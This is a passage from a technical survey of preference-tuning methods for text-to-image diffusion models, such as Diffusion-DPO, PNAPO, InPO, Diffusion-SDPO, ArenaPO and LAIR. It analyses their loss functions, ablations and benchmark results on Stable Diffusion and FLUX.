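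Updating the reference accounts for most of the gain in an ablation that adds the changes one at a time. It raised the average from 69.4% to 76.8% on its own. Oversampling high-noise steps brought the average to 77.0%, and adding λ(t) brought it to 78.8%. Without reference updates, oversampling lowered the average to 67.8%. In the later version of the study, applying both timestep corrections without reference updates lowered the PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores below those of standard Diffusion-DPO.

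The reward's scale is therefore uneven, but correcting it accounts for about two points of a gain of more than nine, and helps only after the reference has begun to move. The larger obstacle was that the standard method changes the model so little. Loosening the constraint alone did not overcome this, since cutting β fivefold had not changed the average.

The full method also raised reward accuracy, from 48.3% to 60.1%. SFT, Diffusion-KTO and DSPO all scored between 50% and 52%. The denoising error can therefore carry some information about preferences on new pairs, even when it is computed with forward noising at a single timestep. But some of the models near 50% produce images almost as good as the full method's by these measures, so a model can apparently improve without an accurate reward.

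### Storing the noise that made the image

A flow model with a deterministic sampler maps each starting noise to one image along a nearly straight path. PNAPO (Lu et al.) stores each image's starting noise and trains on it instead of newly drawn random noise.

The prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million prompts written by users of image generators. Offensive prompts and near-duplicates are removed, the rest are grouped into 100 clusters by meaning, and 200 are taken from each cluster. The model to be tuned then generates two images for each of the 20,000 prompts, with 50 sampling steps per image. HPSv2.1 scores both images, and the one with the higher score is the winner. Each entry in the dataset contains the prompt, both images, both starting noises and the difference in score. Generating the images takes two million denoiser evaluations for each model.

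The loss has the form of Flow-DPO with a coefficient that does not depend on the timestep. The difference lies in the noised images and their targets. If x_T is the stored noise for an image x_0, then

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_T, with velocity x_T − x_0

The state x_t lies on the straight line between the noise and the image the model generated from that noise, so it should be close to a state the model passed through.

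Lu and colleagues argue that the stored noise approximates the model's own chains more closely than independent noise does, measured by KL divergence. Their inequality holds if the straight line is at least as good an approximation for the stored noise as for random noise. This is plausible because only the stored noise led to the image, but their derivation does not prove it. The stored noise also comes from the model before training, and as training changes the model, the same noise begins to produce a different image.

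Storing the noise also changes the meaning of the reward. If the paths were perfectly straight, the reference model's velocity at every point on a path would equal x_T − x_0, and its error would be zero on both winners and losers. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so its error would be zero too. Training could not begin, because the gradient of a squared error is zero at its minimum.

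PNAPO can learn because real paths bend a little. On a winner, the loss straightens the path from the stored noise to the image. Rectified flow uses the same kind of training, on a model's own noise and images, to allow sampling in fewer steps. On a loser, the loss drives the velocity away from the straight path. The reward therefore measures how directly the model goes from a particular noise to a particular image. It no longer estimates the image's probability, and the ELBO derivation gives it little support.

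PNAPO also varies β. It multiplies the base value by

f = 2 sigmoid(δr) − 1

where δr is the difference between the two images' HPSv2.1 scores. This factor is 0 for a tie, 0.46 for a difference of 1 and 0.91 for a difference of 3. Near-ties thus have little influence, which makes sense because their labels are the least reliable. A second factor halves β between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, so that the reference model restrains later training less.

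The table gives median scores on 3,200 HPDv2 prompts and the overall GenEval score.

| Model | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Untuned | 30.75 | 22.68 | 0.68 |
| | SFT | 30.83 | 22.76 | – |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 31.13 | 22.74 | 0.69 |
| | PNAPO | 31.62 | 22.85 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Untuned | 30.50 | 22.95 | 0.65 |
| | SFT | 29.99 | 23.09 | – |
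| | Diffusion-DPO | 30.84 | 22.97 | 0.66 |
| | PNAPO | 31.71 | 23.19 | 0.69 |

PNAPO scored highest on every measure in the table and used a twelfth of Diffusion-DPO's GPU-hours. About half of the GenEval gain for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came from counting, which rose from 0.56 to 0.71, while its score for placing objects correctly stayed at 0.32. In a user study, ten people each judged 20 pairs of images from the tuned FLUX and other versions of the model. They preferred PNAPO 56% of the time overall, 72% for visual appeal and 52% for matching the text. With 200 judgements, the margin of error is about seven points, so visual appeal is the only clear advantage.

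The gain depends on both the stored noise and the varying β. On FLUX, Diffusion-DPO scored 30.84 on HPSv2.1. Stored noise alone raised this to 31.08, and the varying β alone raised it to 30.96. Together they raised it to 31.71, a gain of 0.87, compared with 0.36 for the sum of the separate gains. Most of the improvement over stored noise alone came from the factor f, since stored noise with only f reached 31.66. The two probably work better together because stored noise makes the margin less noisy, so a finer treatment of the labels has more effect.

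The evaluation risks being circular, because HPSv2.1 labels the pairs, sets f and scores the results. But when Lu and colleagues labelled the pairs with PickScore instead, the HPSv2.1 score still reached 31.49, so the improvement does not come only from fitting HPSv2.1.

The ablation gives an estimate of how much random noising lowers the score. Replacing the random noise with the true noise added 0.24 to a score that Diffusion-DPO had raised by 0.34. The improvement is large relative to Diffusion-DPO's gain, though that gain was itself small. Because PNAPO needs the true noise, it can't use collections like Pick-a-Pic, which hold human judgements but not the noise each image was generated from.

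### Recovering the noise from the image

*InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, tries to reconstruct the missing noise using DDIM inversion, which runs DDIM, a deterministic sampler for diffusion models, in reverse. Starting from a finished image, the procedure repeatedly predicts the noise and moves to a slightly noisier state. This yields a noised image from which the model should be able to return to something close to the original.

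InPO treats the denoiser as a generator that can go from any timestep to a clean image in one step, and assigns the image's reward directly to the noised state. The resulting loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with noise recovered by inversion in place of random noise, plus a correction for inversion error. Unlike PNAPO, InPO works on existing data. Lu and colleagues trained on the 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 that have a clear winner.

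Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with InPO took 57.6 GPU-hours, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO. The InPO run lasted 400 updates of 1,024 pairs each, less than half a pass through the data. The median HPS score on HPDv2 prompts was 26.65 for the untuned model, 27.43 for Diffusion-DPO and 28.52 for InPO.

InPO's model had an advantage, however, because Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the winners. They recommend this step for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the images in Pick-a-Pic are better than those the model produces. That difference in quality also helps to explain why SFT does so well in the comparison by Kang and colleagues. Without this fine-tuning, InPO scored 28.24 on HPS, still well above Diffusion-DPO. Its aesthetic score was slightly lower, at 5.65 against 5.69. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the initial fine-tuning.

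The accuracy of the inversion mattered little. The standard version used ten inversion steps. The HPS score was 28.51 with three steps and 28.57 with 30, although the longer inversion more than doubled the training time. PickScore rose a little more clearly, from 21.83 to 21.96. If the benefit came from following the model's exact path, a crude three-step reconstruction should have lost much of it, so the noise seems to need only some relation to the image.

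On the larger SDXL model, InPO's better noise did not improve every aspect of the images. InPO won 65.8% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO when scored by HPS, but only 46.9% when scored by CLIP.

### Which timesteps should receive the reward

People judge finished images, so any division of the reward among timesteps rests on an assumption. Diffusion-DPO divides it equally. Shi and colleagues derive a different division from what each timestep implies about the final image. Their method, denoised distribution estimation, splits the sampling chain at a random timestep t. It replaces the part from pure noise to t with forward noising, adding a correction term for the model's error, and covers the part from t to the clean image with a single DDIM step.

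The single step changes the loss from squared noise errors to squared errors in the predicted clean image, which equal the squared noise errors multiplied by (σ_t / α_t)². This factor grows steeply with noise. Shi and colleagues argue that it weakens training at high noise, because even a small departure from the reference gives a large margin there, and the gradient vanishes when the margin is large. The correction term is largest when t is small and weakens training at low noise in the same way, so most of the training happens at the middle timesteps.

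They tested whether the middle timesteps matter most by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the ordinary loss on selected timesteps. The untuned model had a CLIP score of 0.320. Training on all 1,000 timesteps raised it to 0.331, and training only on steps 200 to 700 raised it to 0.332. Training only on the lowest-noise tenth also helped. But training only on the highest-noise tenth lowered the score to below 0.23, meaning the images had largely stopped matching their prompts.

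This conflicts less than it seems to with the extra weight that Kang and colleagues give to high-noise steps. As with β_t in Flow-DPO, a larger coefficient strengthens a pair's gradient at first, but the gradient then fades after a smaller change in the model. Kang and colleagues found that oversampling high-noise steps moved the model far from its starting point at those steps, and that adding λ(t) reduced this movement and improved the scores. In both studies, a larger coefficient at high noise helped, although more training there was harmful on its own.

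In the Flow-DPO video experiments, weighting noise errors equally across noise levels also did worse than increasing their weight with noise. The three studies use different models and losses, but together they suggest that equal weights make the coefficient too small at high noise. They don't show whether a larger coefficient helps by adding useful gradient or by limiting damage.

The ablation by Shi and colleagues supports the change to clean-image errors more than it supports the full derivation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the complete method reached a CLIP score of 0.341, compared with 0.331 for equal weighting. Using only the single DDIM step gave a CLIP score of 0.339 and a slightly higher PickScore than the complete method. Using only the correction term gave CLIP and HPS scores below those of the untuned model.

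*DDSPO* (2025) creates a preference at every timestep, so it doesn't have to divide a single reward among them. It compares the reference model's predictions under the original prompt with its predictions under a degraded version, and trains the model towards the former and away from the latter. This requires no human labels. But because the preferences come from how the reference model responds to its prompt, training on them can more readily improve how closely the model follows the prompt than give it a taste that the reference model lacks.

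### Models distilled to a few steps

Distillation trains a network to reproduce in one to four steps what the original model does in dozens. The distilled network may have the same inputs and outputs as a denoiser, but at a high-noise step it returns one sharp image, whereas an ordinary denoiser returns an average over many. Diffusion-DPO relies on a link between squared error and an ELBO, which no longer holds for the distilled network. If a noised photograph has many plausible originals, the network may have a large error only because it returned a different plausible original from the true one.

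The ordinary denoising loss also pulls a timestep-distilled network back towards the average. *Tuning Timestep-Distilled Diffusion Model Using Pairwise Sample Optimization* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that naively fine-tuning with this loss makes the outputs blurry. One can tune the original model and distil it again, but distillation usually takes far more compute than the tuning.

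Their alternative still uses pairwise comparisons, but it compares training images with samples from the distilled model and raises the likelihood of the training images relative to those samples. This can shift the outputs towards the training data while preserving the model's ability to generate in a few steps. The method can use pairs made in advance as well as fresh ones, so distillation does not rule out offline preference training.

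Short sampling chains also remove one of the main reasons for using forward noising. D3PO was resource-intensive partly because it had to store 20 to 50 states for every image. A four-step chain has only a handful, and if the sampler adds Gaussian noise between steps, the probability of each step can be computed exactly. For a distilled model, keeping the real chain therefore takes fewer resources than it did for the original model, and is better founded than using a denoising error.

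## Does a larger preference margin mean better images?

Diffusion-DPO trains a model to widen the preference margin, which compares the changes in the model's denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images. The margin can widen even when both errors grow, as long as the error on the rejected image grows more. The assumption that wider margins go with better images may therefore not hold.

### One margin from two different models

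In the earlier worked example, with βTω_t = 50 and reference errors of 1.00, a model with errors of 0.98 on the winner and 1.01 on the loser has a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. A model that is worse than the reference on both images (1.02 and 1.05) has the same margin and loss, because 0.02 − 0.05 is also −0.03. The multiplier on the gradient is also the same, so the loss does not distinguish the better model from the worse one.

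A similar problem in language models is called likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO sharply lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers on test data, and identifies the similarity between the two answers as an important cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) produced the effect by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, so it doesn't require long outputs or conflicts between training examples.

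A fall in the winner's probability is sometimes correct. In the earlier example with three outputs, B beats A, but B's optimal probability is 0.34, below its reference probability of 0.39, because C is better than both. However, the loss on a pair does not control which outputs gain the probability that the winner loses. In a language model, other outputs must gain it because the probabilities sum to one. A diffusion model's ELBO is only a lower bound, so the ELBOs of all images can fall together, in which case the network has become a worse denoiser.

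### Training runs in which both errors rise

Fu and colleagues tracked the winner's and loser's errors while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with standard Diffusion-DPO. The margin widened as intended, but both errors rose. With prolonged training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. PickScore and HPSv2 rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong et al., 2025) describes the same pattern in video generators. The loss dropped abruptly while both errors grew, and training often collapsed, producing videos with a grid-like blur.

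The most severe case is FLUX.1-dev, which Fu and colleagues tuned on 186,000 pairs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, standard Diffusion-DPO cut its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23. At 10⁻⁷, the score stayed at 0.66 and the other measures barely changed.

### When the push away from the loser harms the winner

Every update includes a descent step on the winner's error. That error can still rise because the same weights process both images. Let a be the gradient of the winner's error with respect to the weights, b the gradient of the loser's error, and λ the weight on the loser's gradient. Leaving out the multiplier that both share, a step of size η changes the weights by

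Δθ = −η ( a − λb )

To first order, the winner's error changes by

a·Δθ = −η ( ‖a‖² − λ a·b )

If a·b is zero or negative, the winner's error does not rise for any λ. If a·b is positive, the condition is

λ ≤ ‖a‖² / (a·b)

Standard Diffusion-DPO has a loser weight of λ = 1. Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 1). Then ‖a‖² = 1 and a·b = 2, so any loser weight above 0.5 makes the winner worse. The table shows the effect of one step.

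| λ | Change in weights | Winner's error | Loser's error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η(1, 1) | rises by η | rises by 3η | widens |
| 0.5 | η(0, 0.5) | unchanged | rises by 0.5η | widens |
| 0.25 | η(−0.5, 0.25) | falls by 0.5η | falls by 0.75η | narrows |

At λ = 1 the denoising errors on both images rise and the margin widens, as in the training curves. At λ = 0.25 both errors fall, but the margin narrows. Preventing the winner's error from rising can therefore reduce the margin.

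The conflict tends to get worse as training continues. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error itself, so the pull towards the winner weakens as its error shrinks, while the push away from the loser strengthens as its error grows. In *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability they saw to this property. Their method limits the size of the loser's gradient but keeps its direction. In their tests on paintings, it trained more than ten times faster than the original loss.

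### The Diffusion-SDPO safeguard

Fu and colleagues built a method, Diffusion-SDPO, on the first-order condition. Computing it from the full gradients a and b lengthened an update from 183 to 314 seconds. They therefore use the gradients with respect to the network's output, g^w for the winner and g^l for the loser, which are just the errors in the two noise predictions. The loser's weight becomes

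λ = (1 − μ) ‖g^w‖² / (g^w · g^l)

The engineer chooses the safety margin μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The method caps λ at 1 and sets it to 1 when g^w · g^l is zero or negative. An update then takes 184 seconds.

This shortcut loses the guarantee. The exact bound contains a further factor that depends on how each output responds to the weights, and Fu and colleagues rely on μ to account for it. Suppose g^w = (1, 0) and g^l = (0, 2), and a single weight moves both components of the output equally. Since g^w · g^l = 0, the method sets λ = 1. But the gradients with respect to that weight are 1 and 2, so the true limit on λ is 0.5 and the update raises the winner's error. Changing μ would not prevent this, because the method sets λ = 1 here whatever μ is.

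Even the exact condition holds only for small steps, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only one pair at a time. A real update averages thousands of pairs, and the loser in one pair can still raise the error on the winner in another.

The choice of μ matters a great deal. The FLUX experiments used μ = 0.99, and λ was typically about 0.1. Without the factor 1 − μ, the formula would have given about 10, which the cap reduces to 1, the same as standard Diffusion-DPO, so the protection in this case came from μ. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, holding λ constant throughout training gave roughly two thirds of the full method's improvement in PickScore and HPSv2. Much of the benefit therefore comes from weakening the loser term, even when its strength doesn't adapt to each pair.

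The safeguard did change the training curves. The winner's error fell early and stayed low. The loser's error fell too, but by less, so the margin still widened. The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 prompts.

| Base model | Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untuned | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | 0.3480 | −0.05 |
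| | SFT | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.3591 | 0.66 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.3552 | 0.17 |
| | Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 5.87 | 0.3600 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | Untuned | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 6.13 | 0.3847 | 0.90 |
| | SFT | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 5.97 | 0.3806 | 0.85 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 6.14 | 0.3840 | 1.02 |
| | Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 6.13 | 0.3879 | 1.03 |

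Averaged over the five measures, images from Diffusion-SDPO beat those from Diffusion-DPO in 67.9% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 55.1% on SDXL.

Fu and colleagues also tuned Ovis-U1, a model with 3.6 billion parameters that generates and edits images. Standard DPO barely changed its scores. The safeguard raised HPSv2 from 0.2986 to 0.3082 and the score on GEdit-EN, an editing benchmark, from 6.42 to 6.60. GenEval stayed at 0.89.

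On FLUX, the safeguarded run reached a GenEval score of 0.71 at the learning rate that had ruined the standard run. However, Fu and colleagues tried standard Diffusion-DPO at only two learning rates, a hundredfold apart, and a rate between them might also have improved the model.

### Other ways to restrain the loser term

Du and colleagues leave the loser term unchanged and add an SFT term on the winner. They set its strength equal to the multiplier that DPO applies to the pair, so the winner's gradient gets twice the weight of the loser's. This is equivalent to λ = 0.5, exactly the limit in the worked example, so a pair with a stronger conflict would still harm the winner. Performance improved as they increased the strength of the SFT term and levelled off at around this value.

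The problem can persist even with fresh data. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies diffusion models to control tasks, includes a Diffusion-DPO baseline that trains on new samples from the current model. This baseline could still lower its loss by raising the error on losers. Training became much more stable after several changes, including a cap on the loser's contribution.

### When losers become more likely

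Because the loss depends only on a difference, both images can also become more likely. In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues found this in D3PO, which trains on the model's own sampling chains. The rejected images' probability relative to the reference model kept rising with each of the three rewards they used to determine preferences.

RDPO adds a penalty that applies only when the trained model gives a step from the losing image more probability than the reference model. On prompts about animals, the penalty raised D3PO's average aesthetic score from 6.46 to 7.33, compared with 5.79 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The same scorer had supplied the training preferences, so the gain is stronger evidence of better optimisation than of better images. The penalty would have no effect in the Diffusion-DPO runs where the trained model's error on the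 losing image already exceeds the reference model's.

Wu and colleagues also argue that existing methods give biased rewards to individual steps. Some methods score a noisy state by predicting the clean image from it and applying a reward model to the prediction. That score reflects the whole chain up to that point. RDPO instead uses the change in score over one step, so a step that raises the score from 3 to 4 counts as better than one that lowers it from 6 to 5.

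This correction matters when the two steps start from different states. RDPO draws both candidates from the same noisy state, so subtracting that state's score from both cannot change which is higher. The new step reward did raise the aesthetic score to 7.28, from 6.96 for the method RDPO builds on, but the argument for the correction does not explain the gain.

### Overfitting and loss of variety

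Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025), in *SEE-DPO*, concentrate on overfitting. In their D3PO runs, the reward kept rising while the images became repetitive and distorted. They add an entropy bonus to the reward objective, a term that grows as the model's outputs become more varied. The result is the ordinary objective with p_ref replaced by a flatter distribution, proportional to

p_ref^( 1/(1 + γ) )

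where γ sets the strength of the bonus. At γ = 3, the value they chose for Diffusion-DPO, an image that the reference model makes 10,000 times less often than another counts as only 10 times less likely. The trained model can therefore move towards rare images at a lower penalty.

On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the bonus raised Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward from 0.14 to 0.33. The average pixel difference between images for the same prompt rose from 0.374 to 0.430. In the loss, however, the bonus only multiplies both of the trained model's errors by 1 + γ. The loss still depends on the difference between them, so the margin can widen while both errors rise.

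The evidence of overfitting is also weaker for offline methods. Shekhar and colleagues saw early overfitting in D3PO and another online method, each trained on 4,000 prompts. They did not see it in Diffusion-DPO, and suggest that the much larger fixed dataset prevented it. Standard Diffusion-DPO also barely changed the pixel difference from the untuned model's 0.375, while D3PO reduced it to 0.246.

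### Errors that lead away from natural images

The direction of an error may matter more than its size. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that natural images lie near a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it produces distortions. Squared error doesn't distinguish between these movements because it measures only their size.

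The problem appears in a small diffusion model of points on a circle in 32 dimensions. Points on the right half are winners and those on the left are losers. Diffusion-DPO moved the samples towards the right half, but many of them left the circle.

Their method, APO, measures a prediction error δ by

‖δ‖² + κ‖Jᵀδ‖²

where κ is a constant and the matrix J describes how the reference model's noise prediction responds to small changes in the noised image. It responds most strongly to changes that lead off the surface. With κ = 0.8, an error in a direction where the response has strength 3 counts 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 times as much as under squared error. In the circle experiment, APO's samples moved to the right half and stayed close to the circle.

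The extra weight also applies to losers, for which larger errors lower the loss. It can still limit movement off the surface, because a smaller change in those directions widens the margin enough to shrink the gradient.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, APO raised ImageReward on HPSv2 prompts to 0.69, from 0.34 for Diffusion-DPO. FID, measured against real photographs, fell from about 20 to 16.65 during APO training. It generally rose under both Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-SDPO, so keeping the winner's error from rising was not enough to keep the images close to real ones. APO's gain depends on κ. Its PickScore was 22.01 at κ = 0.8 and 21.73 at κ = 1, but 21.43 at κ = 0.4, below Diffusion-DPO's 21.55.

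### Subtracting the losers at sampling time

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use the losers without ever raising a denoising error. They fine-tune two copies of the model with the ordinary denoising loss, one on the winners and the other on the losers. At each sampling step they combine the predictions:

ε = ε_ref + w ( ε_winners − ε_losers )

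This has the same form as CFG, with preference replacing the prompt. Both copies remain ordinary denoisers, and features shared by the two sets of images tend to cancel in the difference.

Averaged over six measures and two prompt sets, the combination beat untuned SDXL in 70.8% of comparisons, compared with 65.2% for a released Diffusion-DPO model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the figures were 68.8% and 63.8%. A simpler version adds w times the difference between a DPO-tuned model and the reference. It reached 70.3% on SDXL but 63.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, no better than DPO alone.

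The two-copy version samples more slowly because it needs three predictions per step instead of one. Jiang and colleagues also distilled it into a single network, which still outscored the alternatives they tested. Scores rose until the guidance strength w reached about 6 and then fell, and the images became less natural. A user can lower w after training, whereas damage from the DPO loss is in the model's weights.

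### What losers add to supervised fine-tuning

*TeleBoost* (2026), a study of video generation, gives the main argument for keeping the loser term, despite the trouble it causes, rather than training on winners alone. Losers show specific faults, such as static frames and warped shapes, that SFT cannot easily penalise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers some support from language models. It removed the push away from rejected answers early in DPO training, when a diagnostic score suggested that the push was harmful, and win rates fell. In image generation, DiffusionNFT collapsed without its negative term.

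The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 point the other way. SFT beats Diffusion-DPO on all five measures in Fu and colleagues' comparison, and has the higher average win rate in Kang and colleagues' comparison. Diffusion-SDPO with μ = 0.9, which makes the loser term much weaker, ends up close to SFT, slightly ahead on three measures and behind on two. The losers seem to have added little in that run. A run with λ fixed at zero would measure their contribution directly, since it would remove only the push away from the loser.

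On SDXL, SFT lowered all five scores below the untuned model's, while Diffusion-SDPO raised four and left the aesthetic score unchanged. The quality of the data probably explains the difference. Imitating Pick-a-Pic winners helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 because they are better than its own images, but SDXL is a stronger model, and imitating the same winners can make its images worse. Losers are often similar in quality to winners, so subtracting their training signal cancels part of this effect and leaves what distinguishes a winner from a loser.

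Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. On HPSv2 prompts, their tuned SDXL beat the untuned model 81.2% of the time, the SFT model 58.2% of the time and the Diffusion-DPO model 60.3% of the time. This suggests that SFT improved SDXL about as much as Diffusion-DPO did, so the harm that Fu and colleagues found may depend on how SFT was run.

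## How much can a fixed set of preference pairs teach?

A stored preference pair records a prompt, two images and one person's choice between them, but not how much better the winner is. The DPO loss therefore treats a winner with slightly nicer lighting the same as a winner that is the only image to show the right object. One could measure the gap by showing the same two images to many people, since under the Bradley-Terry model the share who prefer the winner determines the difference in reward. A single choice does not show the size of the gap, and the loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the margin grows.

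The pair also doesn't show whether either image resembles what the model now produces. Both may be better than anything the model can make, or have faults the model no longer produces. This mismatch tends to grow during training.

### Pick-a-Pic v2

Most offline experiments on image models use Pick-a-Pic v2, which has roughly a million entries. Users of a web app wrote the prompts and chose between two generated images, or declared a tie. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removed the 12% of entries that were ties, which left 851,293 pairs for 58,960 distinct prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt. The dataset therefore contains more information about a prompt than any single pair does.

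The images come from a narrow range of generators. *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 13, of which 11 are versions of SDXL, mostly beta releases. The other two are Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2. This helps explain why imitating the preferred images improves Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is older than all 13, but can make SDXL worse, since it is close to its own beta versions.

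Changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the loss. Li and colleagues also trained standard Diffusion-DPO on HPD v3, a newer collection that includes images from FLUX and Kolors as well as real photographs. On HPSv2 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward of 0.58 after training on HPD v3, compared with 0.17 after training on Pick-a-Pic. For SDXL, both datasets gave about 1.02. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the Pick-a-Pic figures match those published earlier by Fu and colleagues, while the HPD v3 figures come from new training runs.

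### Quality gaps from a ranking of generators

Li and colleagues' method, ArenaPO, estimates the gap in each pair from the generators that made the two images. It treats every comparison in the dataset as a match between two generators. Each generator has an estimated ability μ, with uncertainty σ. When generator 1 beats generator 2, its estimate rises:

μ_1 ← μ_1 + (σ_1²/k) V( (μ_1 − μ_2)/k ), where V(u) = φ(u)/Φ(u)

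φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The constant k² is the sum of the two uncertainties σ² and the variance due to chance in a single match. V is small for an expected win and large for an upset, so upsets move the estimates most. The loser's estimate falls in a similar way.

After a pass through the dataset, the method returns to the individual pairs. It treats the quality of each image as a random draw from a normal distribution with its generator's μ and σ. Let d = μ_w − μ_l be the difference between the winner's generator and the loser's, and let s² = σ_w² + σ_l². Given that the winner did win, the expected gap in quality is

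Q = d + s φ(d/s)/Φ(d/s)

Q is always positive. In HPD v3, a win for FLUX over HunyuanDiT has d = 4.80 and Q = 4.80. A win for Stable Diffusion 1.4 over VQ-Diffusion is an upset, with d = −3.62 and Q = 0.32.

The training loss subtracts the gap from the difference in implicit rewards:

L = −log sigmoid( βTω_t [ δ_w − δ_l − γQ ] )

Each δ is the reference model's denoising error minus the trained model's, and γ = 0.001 brings Q to the same scale. The margin is now zero when the winner's δ exceeds the loser's by γQ, rather than when the two are equal. With a typical coefficient of 2,500, a gap of Q = 4.80 subtracts 12 from the margin. The multiplier on the gradient then starts near 1 instead of one half, and stays there until the difference between the two δs approaches 0.0048. A gap of 0.32 subtracts only 0.8, so the multiplier starts at 0.69.

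All the gaps can be computed before training. The method needs no reward model, only a record of which generator made each image. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested on HPSv2 prompts. In one row, Q is replaced with 2 for every pair.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.3591 | 0.66 |
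| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.3552 | 0.17 |
| Gap of 2 for every pair | 0.2174 | 0.2836 | 5.85 | 0.3602 | 0.64 |
| ArenaPO | 0.2184 | 0.2842 | 5.86 | 0.3619 | 0.69 |

ArenaPO won 79.0% of comparisons with the untuned model and outscored Diffusion-DPO on every measure. But the constant gap, which contains no information about the pairs, accounts for 75% to 94% of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO, depending on the measure. It mainly keeps the gradient strong for longer, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that standard Diffusion-DPO changes the model too little. The estimated gaps add some further improvement. On K-Sort Eval, an automatic benchmark designed to agree with human votes, the untuned model scored 20.03, the constant gap 21.16 and ArenaPO 21.63.

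The formula for Q uses σ as the spread in quality between a generator's images, but σ measures uncertainty about the generator's average ability. The quality of real images probably varies much more than σ. With the fitted values, Stable Diffusion 1.4 should beat VQ-Diffusion only about once in 1,000 matches. If the quality of each generator's images had a standard deviation of 4, the two gaps above would be 6.8 and 3.4 instead of 4.8 and 0.32. ArenaPO may therefore give too little weight to pairs in which a weak generator made an unusually good image.

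The HPD v3 ranking also oddly puts VQ-Diffusion above both Midjourney and real photographs, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 above SDXL. The estimates may partly reflect which prompts each generator happened to be given and what it happened to be compared with.

### Scores for a whole list of images

Pick-a-Pic has many images for each prompt, and Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, train on all of them together. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, first scores every image with PickScore. For a prompt with N images and scores r_1, …, r_N, it computes a weight for each image:

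p_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ), w_i = p_i − 1/N

The temperature τ sets how strongly the best images dominate. Subtracting 1/N makes the weights sum to zero, so images with above-average p get positive weights and the rest get negative ones. If four images have p = 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, their weights are 0.45, −0.05, −0.17 and −0.23.

Let s_i be the image's implicit reward, defined like δ above. The loss is

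L = −Σ_i w_i s_i + (λ/N) Σ_i s_i²

averaged over prompts, timesteps and noise. The first term raises the implicit reward of images with positive weights and lowers it for the rest. The second penalises large changes in either direction. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives the optimum:

s_i = N w_i / (2λ)

Each image has a finite target, whereas widening the margin of a DPO pair with one label always lowers the loss. An image ranked below one other image but above most of the rest can still have a positive target.

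The bound is loose in practice. The lowest possible target is −1/(2λ), which is −2,000 at the published value λ = 0.00025. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the squared error is a sum over the 16,384 numbers in the compressed image, so under this loss the error on a poor image can rise by about 0.12 per number. That is about 200 times the 0.0006 difference that gives a typical Diffusion-DPO pair a margin of 1.5. The derivation also treats the implicit rewards as separate variables, but in a network with shared weights, raising the error on one image can still raise it on another.

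Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on lists of up to 30 images in about 24 GPU-hours. Its GenEval score rose from 0.42 to 0.51, compared with 0.43 for Diffusion-DPO, although the training scores came only from PickScore. Accuracy improved most on prompts with two objects, from 39% to 60%. SDXL's GenEval score rose from 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.57 for Diffusion-DPO, but its counting score fell from 0.43 to 0.40.

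Wang and colleagues removed information from the scores to find out which part of them mattered. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts.

| Training signal | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 21.24 | 0.2738 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 0.2773 | 0.35 |
| LAIR, order of the images only | 21.73 | 0.2822 | 0.58 |
| LAIR, best image only | 21.94 | 0.2852 | 0.78 |
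| LAIR, full scores | 21.99 | 0.2860 | 0.81 |

Using only the identity of the best image gave more than 90% of the full improvement on all three measures. The sizes of the gaps added little, as in ArenaPO.

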